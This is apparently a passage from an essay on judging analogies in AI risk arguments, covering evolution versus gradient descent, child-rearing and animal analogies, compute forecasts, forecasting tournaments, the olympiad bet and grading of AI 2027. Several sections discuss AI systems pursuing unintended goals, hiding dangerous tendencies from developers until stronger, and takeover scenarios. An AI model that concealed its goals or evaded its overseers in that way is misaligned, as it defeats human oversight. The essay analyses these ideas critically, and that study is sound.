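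Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument by analogy. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it is more like Antarctica now than it was then. But cold makes life harder, so the analogy supports life on ancient Mars better than life on Mars today.

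In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse separated the similarities between two cases from the connections within each case. She wanted observable similarities, a causal connection in the familiar case between the shared features and the inferred one, and no known difference in anything essential to that connection. Paul Bartha's later version, from 2010, also allows other connections, such as a mathematical proof, and lets the connection determine which differences matter. Their accounts suggest three questions:

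- What do the two cases have in common?
- In the familiar case, what connects those shared features to the one we want to infer?
- Does the new case differ in a way that would break the connection?

Reid had a good answer only to the first, since he did not show that moons or rotation have much to do with life.

### Natural selection and what people want

Natural selection favoured traits that led to more surviving descendants, yet people want many other things. They use contraception, and few of those who could afford ten children have that many. Soares and others infer that an AI may also end up with aims its developers did not intend.

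Most current training uses gradient descent. A program measures how far a system's output falls short of a target, then slightly adjusts all the system's parameters (the numbers that determine what it does) to reduce the shortfall. Hesse set out analogies in two columns, and this one looks as follows.

| | Natural selection | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | inherited traits | parameters |
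| What counts as success | more surviving descendants | a better score on training tasks |
| What does not count directly | whether the animal wants descendants | whether the AI wants what its developers want |
| What happens later | people invent contraception | the AI gains new abilities and meets new situations |
| Result | people pursue other aims | the AI may pursue other aims |

For most of human history, people who wanted sex and loved their children left descendants whether or not they cared about having descendants as such. Selection therefore could not favour those who cared over those who didn't. The difference became visible only when contraception let people have sex without having children.

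The same thing could happen in training. Suppose a developer trains a robot to fetch a red ball, but the ball always lies in the left corner of the room. A robot that looks for the ball and one that just goes to the left corner would get the same score, but they would behave differently if somebody moved the ball.

A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 essay, pointed out that this argument doesn't need evolution. If we know only that a system scores well, we don't know how it does so, and we can't safely infer what it will do in situations unlike its training. Evolution is one example of this general problem. The argument is stronger in this form because refuting the comparison with evolution removes an example but not the reasoning.

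### Genes, brains and parameters

The essay itself raises the objection that selection and training shape different things. Selection acts on genes, which then build a brain, while gradient descent adjusts the AI's "brain" directly. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, and an adult brain has at least 100 trillion connections. Even one bit per connection would take more than 15,000 times as much information as the genome holds, so genes leave a great deal to learning. The essay expresses doubt that any genome could reliably produce adults who want something as abstract as genetic success, whatever environment they grow up in. If none could, selection's failure to find one is very weak evidence about gradient descent, which can adjust every connection.

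Whether this difference breaks the analogy depends on why people don't want descendants above all else. If it is because genes could not encode such a goal, the analogy fails. If it is because simpler desires worked just as well for a very long time, finer control doesn't help much, since the two robots would still get the same score. Both reasons probably played a part. No early human had the concept of genetic fitness, whereas a language model is trained throughout on text about human aims. This makes the AI case look more hopeful, although a system can represent human aims accurately without pursuing them.

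The AI researcher Quintin Pope has a different objection. He regards ancient and modern humans as separate training runs on different data. A woman born in 2000 who grew up in a city learned her habits there, not on the savannah. Her behaviour differs from that of ancient humans, but no single trained system went from one environment to the other.

A defender of the analogy can answer that people's liking for sugar did stay the same. They inherited it from ancestors who rarely found much sugar, and they now live surrounded by it. That is true, but it changes the analogy, because an inherited liking corresponds more closely to the scoring method that developers choose than to the finished AI. The lesson would then be that a scoring method can produce bad results when circumstances change. This is a useful warning, but developers can revise a scoring method within days if they notice the problem,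 which natural selection could not do.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also questions whether people have strayed so far from what selection favoured. Most people want there to be future people like themselves, and interests that seem to have little to do with reproduction may have helped bring about industry, which allowed the population to grow enormously. A commenter answered that nobody could measure the effect of those interests on population growth, and that people have far more children than they would by chance but far fewer than they could. That can be interpreted as success or failure, but either way we can't infer from it how much harm a similar gap would do in an AI.

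The essay's broadest objection is that we now have better evidence. The fact that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties is a sensible starting point for forecasting the next war's casualties, but it would be absurd to use it for a war already under way, when we could look at reports from the front. Researchers can now observe how trained systems behave outside their training, and according to the essay, even poor evidence of this kind is much better than a comparison with evolution.

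This is right about today's models. A forecast about superintelligence, however, concerns systems that do not exist yet, and evidence from current models helps only as far as the two are alike. Current AI still resembles future AI much more than humans do, so someone who cites evolution and ignores experiments has her priorities wrong.

The essay accepts one weak conclusion, that a process that selects for one thing can produce a creature with other goals. A single example is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often it does, and much of the dispute about AI is about how often.

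### Upbringing as a rival analogy

Another commenter on the essay thought learning within one lifetime was a closer match. A child's brain and a language model both begin with many connections in no particular order, change in small steps, learn from prediction and reward, and take in a great deal of language. The comparison also seems more reassuring, because most children who grow up among decent people share many of their values. Pope and Nora Belrose have argued that AI should be easier to shape than a child, because training can change any of the AI's parameters and parents have no such access to a child's brain.

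Whether an AI can be raised to have good values, as a child can, depends on why a good upbringing works on children. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has compared AI to a baby chimpanzee or a lion cub, which may be charming when young but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. If a chimpanzee can grow up in a loving home and still be dangerous, upbringing must work on children partly because of how human brains develop. An AI learns from human writing but doesn't inherit a human brain, and nobody has shown whether the writing is an adequate substitute for what children inherit.

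Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay on testable theories, asked why Cotra had chosen a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been just as valid. Dogs are friendly partly because people bred the friendly ones for thousands of years. Developers also keep versions of a system that behave well and discard others, so in this respect the dog may be the better comparison. But breeders could see which dogs bit people, and no dog could hide its aggression until it was stronger than the people around it. Before relying on the dog analogy, we would need to know whether developers can spot dangerous tendencies as reliably as breeders could.

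A difference in power affects how reliably upbringing needs to produce good values. Other people can usually restrain an adult who turned out badly, but they might not be able to restrain a superintelligence. The difference doesn't show that upbringing fails to produce good values.

### How much computation the brain needs

In debates about when advanced AI will arrive, the sides are often reversed, and Yudkowsky rejects the analogy with biology. In 1988, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated from studies of the retina that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and human-level AI to arrive, around 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive around 2010.

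Cotra made a much more elaborate estimate for Open Philanthropy in 2020. To guess how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, she used several biological quantities, including the computation in a human brain and in the brains of all the animals in our evolutionary history. She then estimated when developers could afford each amount. *Biological Anchors* reports that she gave a 10% chance of such AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

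Yudkowsky replied in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that brains and computers use computation too differently for us to infer what one needs from the other. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We reject that forecast because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thought we would also reject the forecast based on computation if we knew how brains and future AI systems work, and that our ignorance of both doesn't make it more reliable.

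He also thought the amount of computation needed must fall as researchers learn more. To predict when AI will arrive, we would have to know how fast their knowledge will grow and how much hardware AI would need at each level of knowledge, and we can't get either number from the brain.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered that operations are a better measure than watts. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI steadily improved as it used more power, if it had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power, and if nobody had a better measure. He thought computation came much closer to meeting these conditions. This is the right kind of reply because it connects the quantity to the ability.

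Yudkowsky tried to test that connection on a simpler case. He said that if human engineers could match nature once they had the same computing power, supercomputers should already have been doing better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. Even among animals, the number of neurons is not a reliable guide to intelligence. An African elephant has about 250 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as a person.

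Karnofsky also replied that the report gives a rough upper limit on the computation needed. If researchers can use computation at least as well as evolution did, they should not need more of it, and they may find a method that needs much less. An upper limit depends less on similarity than an exact estimate does, because it still holds if AI works quite differently from a brain. Yudkowsky objected that even an upper limit holds only if somebody knows a method for turning that much computation into intelligence, and he doubted that the methods of 2021 would do it.

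In 2026, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed Cotra's forecast and found that the biological comparisons had mattered less than either side expected. Cotra's model had to cover about twelve powers of ten in computation. It assumed that effective computation, which counts more hardware and better algorithms, would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but the estimate from later data was 10.7.

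| Yearly growth | Time to grow by twelve powers of ten | Effect of a tenfold error about the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 21.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 10.7 times | 11.7 years | 1.0 year |

A tenfold error about the brain would therefore have moved the date by a year or two, while the error about growth moved it by ten years. Most of the error about growth came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the roughly 30% Cotra expected. Alexander also found that the kind of change in method Yudkowsky expected had not occurred. We don't yet know how much computation human-level AI will need, so we still can't say whether the brain was a good guide to it.

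### Whether each side keeps to one standard

Yudkowsky relies on evolution when he discusses what an AI will want, but rejects biological comparisons when others use them to estimate how much computation advanced AI will need. These positions can be consistent, because the argument that training may produce unintended aims requires training to resemble evolution in only a few respects, while using the number of operations in a brain to predict when advanced AI will arrive requires AI and brains to match closely. But Yudkowsky is also nearly certain that the unintended aims would be fatal. The comparison with evolution can't support that much confidence, which would have to come from the causal arguments in his 2025 book with Soares.

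In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that anyone who learned the details of how AI uses computation would come to trust the comparison with brains less, so people should distrust it in advance. Ngo answered that learning the details had made him trust an argument on Yudkowsky's side less. He had once found it fairly convincing that because human abilities rose very quickly by evolution's standards, AI's would too. After studying the human case, he concluded that a sharp shift to culture had caused part of the rise, and that AI training would include nothing like it.

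Yudkowsky replied that AI would have its own advantages, since developers can keep adding computing power to it, which nobody can do to a brain. Ngo said this argument had also weakened when he looked into it, because it was hard at the time to make a trained network benefit from more computation while it was running. Developers have since found ways to do this, and Alexander counts the discovery as one of only two sharp turns in AI's recent history. So a detail that counted against Yudkowsky in 2021 has changed in his favour, and we can't assume that learning more will always weaken an analogy.

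Critics of AI risk arguments should meet the same standard. If they reject the analogy to evolution because evolution differs from gradient descent, but then offer a comparison to children as reassurance, they have to explain why the differences between a child and an AI matter less.

One recent critic says that whenever a sceptic cites an earlier technology, people who fear AI reply "but AI is different", meaning that a superintelligence would be too unlike that technology for the comparison to count. The critic makes the related complaint that they could give this reply to any precedent.

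It is fair to object when someone rejects a precedent only by naming a difference between AI and the earlier technology. The difference has to remove the reason the precedent was reassuring. Earlier machines did not cause permanent mass unemployment, partly because people moved to work that the machines could not do. An AI that could do every job more cheaply would remove that reason. The Mechanize essay uses the precedent of cars, which people made safer by fixing faults as they appeared. Someone who rejects that precedent has to explain why AI failures would be hidden or impossible to recover from, not just point out that an AI is cleverer than a car.

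### Whether to give up analogies

Barnett argued in 2024 that people should mostly stop relying on analogies about AI risk. He listed ten, including comparisons of AI to aliens, nuclear weapons, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice. He thought they established almost nothing about how real AI systems would behave, but gave audiences the impression that somebody had a detailed and credible model. He also complained, as Yudkowsky had about reference classes, that people choose the comparison that suits them. He thought readers on AI safety forums objected much more when he compared AI to domesticated animals than they would have if he had compared it to aliens.

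An advocate who can choose among several comparisons will probably find one that supports her view, even if the view is false. If she has five, and each independently has an even chance of supporting the view whether or not it is true, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Her listeners therefore learn almost nothing from the fact that her chosen comparison fits, and they have to ask what connects the two cases.

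Several readers answered that nobody can think about something new without analogies. One cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who believes this is true of every subject. Another said that Barnett's own later description of future AI systems as "born directly into our society" implicitly compared them to children. This reader considered hidden analogies worse than open ones, because people can quickly look for the flaws in a stated comparison. Barnett replied that he had labelled the passage an evocative picture and had not offered it as an argument.

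The reader was right that analogies are easier to check when they are stated openly, and this is a reason to state them that way. But Barnett can accept this and still ask for a model to replace them. He acknowledged that he had not yet provided such a model himself.

Another commenter, like Hanson in his examples of the hammer and the mask, disliked judging a comparison without asking what it is for. The commenter would reject the question of whether AI is more like an alien or a dog, because the answer depends on what someone is trying to infer.

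One suggestion was to present analogies in pairs. A writer who compares AI to a chimpanzee would also describe the strongest competing analogy, perhaps to a dog, and explain why she prefers her own. This would make it harder to cherry-pick analogies, and it would often lead her to the factor that matters.

### Explanation, hypothesis and evidence

Barnett accepted that analogies can explain an idea or convey a picture, and thought they could serve as evidence if somebody searched for all the relevant cases and counted them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also lists teaching, creativity and persuasion among their uses. An analogy that is good for one of these uses can be bad for another.

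Teachers explain electric current by comparing it to flowing water, which helps even though no one would use the comparison to prove anything about a circuit. A comparison with evolution can likewise explain what it would mean for training to produce unintended aims. But *The Evolution Argument Sucks* warns that listeners may believe they understand how AI training works when they have only understood something about apes. A writer who uses the comparison to teach should say where it stops being accurate.

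Analogies have also suggested many good hypotheses. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect researchers had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people showed that it did. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning, as it does electricity. He knew of no causal connection, so he proposed an experiment.

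According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who call such a guess plausible may mean that it has some probability of being true, or only that it deserves investigation. The tails of Schaumann's mice justified testing the drug, but a doctor would have been reckless to give it to patients on that evidence alone. Some analogies that deserved investigation turned out to be misleading. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound. For years they searched the spectrum for patterns like those of musical notes, but the real explanation came from quantum theory.

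The comparison with evolution can also lead to an experiment. Researchers could train many AI systems on tasks in which an intended goal and an unintended one always go together, as with the ball in the corner, and then test them on tasks that separate the two. They could count how often the systems pursue the unintended goal, and check whether more capable systems do so more or less often.

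## What the record of past predictions shows

Experiments of that kind test one step in the argument about AI. We can test the forecasting methods themselves by looking at how earlier forecasts turned out, and some forecasts about AI are now old enough to check.

The oldest predictions about AI are mostly dates. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and much like earlier predictions whose dates had already passed. This is a good reason to ignore a date that comes without an argument. But it is weak evidence that human-level AI is still far away, because someone who predicts it within twenty years, and repeats the prediction every decade, will eventually be right.

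Old forecasts about other technologies provide a larger sample, but people disagree about how to score them. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky reviewed scores for predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and thought the record of futurists seemed fine. The same year, the software engineer Dan Luu reviewed predictions by other well-known futurists and found that few had come true. He also thought the scores Karnofsky relied on were too generous. Forecasting tournaments avoid much of this disagreement by asking for probabilities and setting the criteria for judging them in advance.

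### A tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts on AI and other dangers and 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within a few years. Participants gave probabilities, explained them, and tried to change one another's minds.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. They could not reward a correct forecast of extinction after the event, so they paid mostly for other things, such as persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of nearer events, and good guesses about what other participants would say. The first two rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential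 Risks”*. The last row comes from Scott Alexander's discussion of the results on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and its expert figure covers only the AI experts.

| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Some later blamed the format, which relied on written comments that might go unanswered for a week. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions when a few central disagreements needed the time. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with.

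There are reasons to be careful with both columns. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, so each estimate may partly reflect a person's general outlook rather than knowledge of AI.

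The format in which people give a probability can also affect their answer. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in …") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% on one form and one in a hundred million on the other. An employee of the institute expected a much weaker effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had thought about the risks before. That is plausible, but even a small fraction of the effect could explain the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

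Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. After reading the results he lowered it to 20–25% and said that the experts and superforecasters had not deferred to each other either.

### How accurate the participants were by 2025

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to AI's actual results on three standard tests of language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

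| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each result favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. The four results are not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them, and a forecaster who missed it once was likely to miss it every time. Multiplying the factors, which gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, would therefore overstate the evidence. It probably carries a weight closer to that of one question than of four. In 2026 the institute said recent test results suggested that the median expert it surveys was still substantially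 underestimating progress.

Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from luck. The experts and the superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

The institute compared individual forecasters with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend, and the forecasters beat neither. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules' success doesn't carry over well to the long-run question. They did well partly on rare events that didn't happen and on quantities that change slowly, and a rule that predicts no change will look accurate in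 every year before a great change.

Both groups expected too much of two other technologies, cheap green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were further off. They expected such machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Different experts answered the climate questions, so these errors don't discredit the AI experts. But they do suggest a less flattering explanation of the AI experts' lead, which is that people who work on a technology expect more from it, and AI happened to advance quickly.

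The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. But the correlations between that accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, for AI and for the other dangers.

This is weaker evidence against a link than it may seem. When participants differ so little in accuracy, luck largely determines their ranking, and a real but modest link would be hard to see. Also, according to the tournament report as quoted by one commenter, the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the results on those could hardly favour either side. Another commenter noted that several forecasters who had done very well in Alexander's own contests gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but this is a small sample, and the commenter admitted to sharing their views.

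### Scoring the 2008 debate

The tournament tested people's judgment. The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky allows a rough test of two methods, because Hanson argued from concepts that economists had already used and Yudkowsky from his own account of causes. These are the side claims on which the author of the later review thought the verdict fairly clear:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
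|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, the hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, hand-coded AI or copies of human brains? | AI | Brains, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one AI help others? | Hardly | Yes | Hanson |
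| Does progress need great computing power? | No, algorithms matter most | Yes, along with accumulated knowledge | Hanson |

The question about computing power is the most important of these. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a mind as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer of that year, or perhaps of 1996. By the reviewer's figures, the computation used in the largest projects doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, a 65,000-fold increase, and most of the striking results depended on that growth. One reader answered that training a system takes enormous computation but running it may not, so Yudkowsky could still be right about the desktop. The reviewer replied that the models people can run at home are much weaker than the best ones, and that Yudkowsky had meant a mind that could learn.

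Readers also disputed the verdict on sharing. Some pointed out that companies usually train each new model from scratch and reuse little of the old one, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Others cited cases where engineers combined models by averaging their parameters, though this seems to work mainly when the models share an early stage of training. The reviewer conceded that people share research and trained components today, but AI systems don't yet trade knowledge among themselves.

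On other points, it isn't clear what the two men had predicted. Hanson thought that AI would need the knowledge human civilisation has built up, while Yudkowsky thought that a good enough design could do without most of it. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero became better than any person at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as evidence for his side. Language models, which came later, learn from a large share of everything people have written. The reviewer thought the evidence now slightly favoured Hanson, but only if language models matter more than game-playing programs for the future of AI.

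Yudkowsky later said GPT-3 had also counted in his favour, because a simple system had learned to do many things. He remembered arguing for something like this against Hanson, pointing out that people design cars without a part of the brain for designing cars. The reviewer couldn't find that argument in the record of the debate. Yudkowsky had said that only a few deep insights separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, which may or may not imply that the resulting system would be simple. Neither man deserves much credit for a prediction that needs this much interpretation afterwards.

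Yudkowsky was clearer about one mistake when he wrote in 2021 that AI in the 2010s had scaled up and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued in 2008. He took this as a sign that events can be more extreme than his most confident predictions. The correction does make AI more urgent, because it moves the expected dates earlier. But it also weakens his account of how one project would pull ahead. He had imagined a small team finding the right algorithms, after which its AI would improve itself. General abilities came instead from large, expensive training runs at several companies that used similar methods.

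The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, and that it is unwise to rely heavily on concepts that have not yet made a successful prediction. The second conclusion fits the evidence, but the sample is five questions that one reader picked out of 700 pages. The questions are also closely related, since both knowledge and improvements spread more easily when designs converge. The record therefore counts somewhat against a sudden jump by a single project. It has no bearing on whether the systems that several companies build together will be safe.

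### A bet on the mathematical olympiad

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano tried to do better by agreeing on a test in advance. Christiano expects gradual change, and mainly predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky doubted that people would see the slower doubling, but by his account the world might end before he could collect on a bet. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the difficulty as telling steady growth from steady growth followed by sudden death, since the two look the same until the end.

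After months of looking, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a disagreement about school mathematics. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had put the chance of a gold medal at 16% or higher.

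In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both reported gold-medal results at the International Math Olympiad. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that its system worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. The system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

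Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so an observer who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Had no AI won gold, the observer would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. These ratios are probably too large as a measure of the two theories, because neither man had spent long on the question. One commenter thought an observer should shift by about 5% instead of doubling, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to shift much.

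He had also written down how a gold medal would change his views. His probability of AI that transforms the world by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. But he warned that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is gradual in fields with heavy investment, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine and there was no trend to extend.

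Shortly before the 2025 contest, on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he gave some reasons for his low estimate. He had at first thought gold was out of reach in 2025, and raised his estimate only after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He thought people tend to overestimate how hard the tasks in their own field are for machines. Even so, he said public AI progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He had thought the most likely route to gold was a specialised theorem prover in a year with easy problems. OpenAI said it had used a general method, which makes its result more surprising on his view than a medal alone would be.

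Christiano lost the bet, but his forecast was nearly the same as the tournament experts' and more than three times the superforecasters' 2.3%. A defender of gradual change can therefore predict AI better than people with excellent general records. Yudkowsky's forecast of "at least 16%" was better still, though he too thought the event unlikely unless he meant much more than 16%.

### Grading *AI 2027*

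*AI 2027* makes many dated predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, early 2026), written by the same authors, estimated that progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The project later revised its grading, but the 65% already depended on how it combined the results. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly as expected. To keep those seven from dominating, the project averaged within categories first and got 58–66%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

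The individual results varied more than that. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. Progress on METR's time horizons was 1.04 times the pace of a curve from the project's original model, but 0.66 times the pace of the graph the project had shared by mistake.

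The lowest mark was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which had progressed at only about 17% of the predicted pace. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a defender of the grading said this was mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting point. The team now thought AI had helped researchers less in early 2025 than it had assumed, so the speedup at the end of the year was close to its old estimate for the beginning. The defender also said that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario.

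If the rest of the story also ran at 65% of the planned speed, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The project expects growth in computing power to slow, which would move the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both estimates assume that the story is right about the order of events and wrong only about their speed. Checking the predictions for 2025 can't test this assumption, because the theft, the automated research and the hidden goals all come later in the story.

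The project also judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. For example, AI agents were impressive but unreliable, and coding agents spread faster than personal assistants. Many people who reject the scenario would have expected the same, and the project admits that a passage about how companies train models was already true when it published the scenario. A riskier prediction, that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, was wrong. The project now puts the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. Hanson had expected advances to spread among companies in this way.

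Any list of good forecasts about AI also leaves out the people who guessed too high and stopped talking about it. *2025 in AI predictions* grades some of their predictions. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and one AI developer gave a 60% chance that a model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Someone who knew only about the tournament might decide to double every forecast of AI progress, but that rule would have worked badly for these predictions.

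### Predicting capabilities and predicting harm

Nearly all of these results concern what AI can do. In a survey at the end of 2024, 421 people forecast both the abilities of AI and some of its effects for the following year. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. These are some of the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

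| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of test scores were mostly good, but the forecasts of revenue were too low by nearly half, and the forecasts of public concern were three times too high. Epoch AI suggests that this is because people had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so a year of results did little to distinguish these groups either.

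The survey also covered OpenAI's own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give much help to people without expert training. This was a mistake about what models can do, however. A high rating means that OpenAI thinks a model could help someone make a weapon, whether or not anyone ever tries.

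A scenario can predict AI's abilities correctly and still be wrong about the harm they cause. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it as right about nearly everything, apart from a few dates. But he had also expected a rise in propaganda written by AI, which didn't happen, although AI had become able to write it. He could predict that ability by extending a trend, but he had no trends to show who would use it, how well the propaganda would work on readers, or how others would respond, and he needed to be right about all three to predict the harm.

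Forecasters can also underestimate harm. Anyone who thought in 2024 that agents would be too clumsy to break into a company's systems by 2026 was wrong, and so was anyone who thought the companies' safeguards would stop them. We have too few cases to say whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. Nobody has a track record of predicting events as severe as an AI takeover.

Better forecasts of capabilities still matter to someone who thinks the risk is low because she expects powerful AI to be far away. If progress is faster than she thought, she should raise her estimate. For many of the tournament's superforecasters, though, the new estimate would still be low. When the organisers asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. A superforecaster who accepted that she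 had been completely wrong about the technology could stay well below the AI experts' 3%, because most of her confidence didn't depend on powerful AI being far away.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One will be settled by asking the philosopher Nick Bostrom whether artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would say yes by then, and the experts gave 9%. The institute plans to check again whether more accurate forecasters tend to hold any particular view of the long-run risks, this time using forecasts made up to eight years ahead.

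## How debaters end up answering different questions

Whether Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists by 2030 depends partly on how AI develops and partly on how he judges it, but everyone who answers that question is forecasting the same event. In most debates about advanced AI, nobody has fixed the question beforehand, so two people with very different estimates may disagree less about the future than they seem to.

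### Which outcomes count as a catastrophe

Suppose Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought there was a 50% chance that AI systems would run the world by 2200. Hanson has long argued that artificial minds which grew out of our civilisation would be our descendants, and that our biological descendants would also come to have values we find strange, so he could accept many of these futures. Yudkowsky expects an AI trained with present methods to want things that no human would value, so he would count nearly all of them as existential catastrophes. If Hanson counted only a tenth of them as catastrophes, he would report a 5% risk and Yudkowsky almost 50%, although they agreed on how likely AI systems were to run the world.

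These figures are invented, and the two men also expect different things to happen. But we can't tell from their stated probabilities of doom how much of the gap comes from their predictions and how much from their values. To find out, we would have to ask each man how likely he thinks AI control is and how bad he thinks it would be.

### Which event gets the name AGI

In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute gave 2050 as the median date among the experts it surveys. Newspapers could report any of these dates as when forecasters expect AGI.

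Part of the difference comes from what the system has to do. The later Metaculus question requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robotic equipment. The institute's definition requires no robot, but the AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation in which people stay ahead would delay the date.

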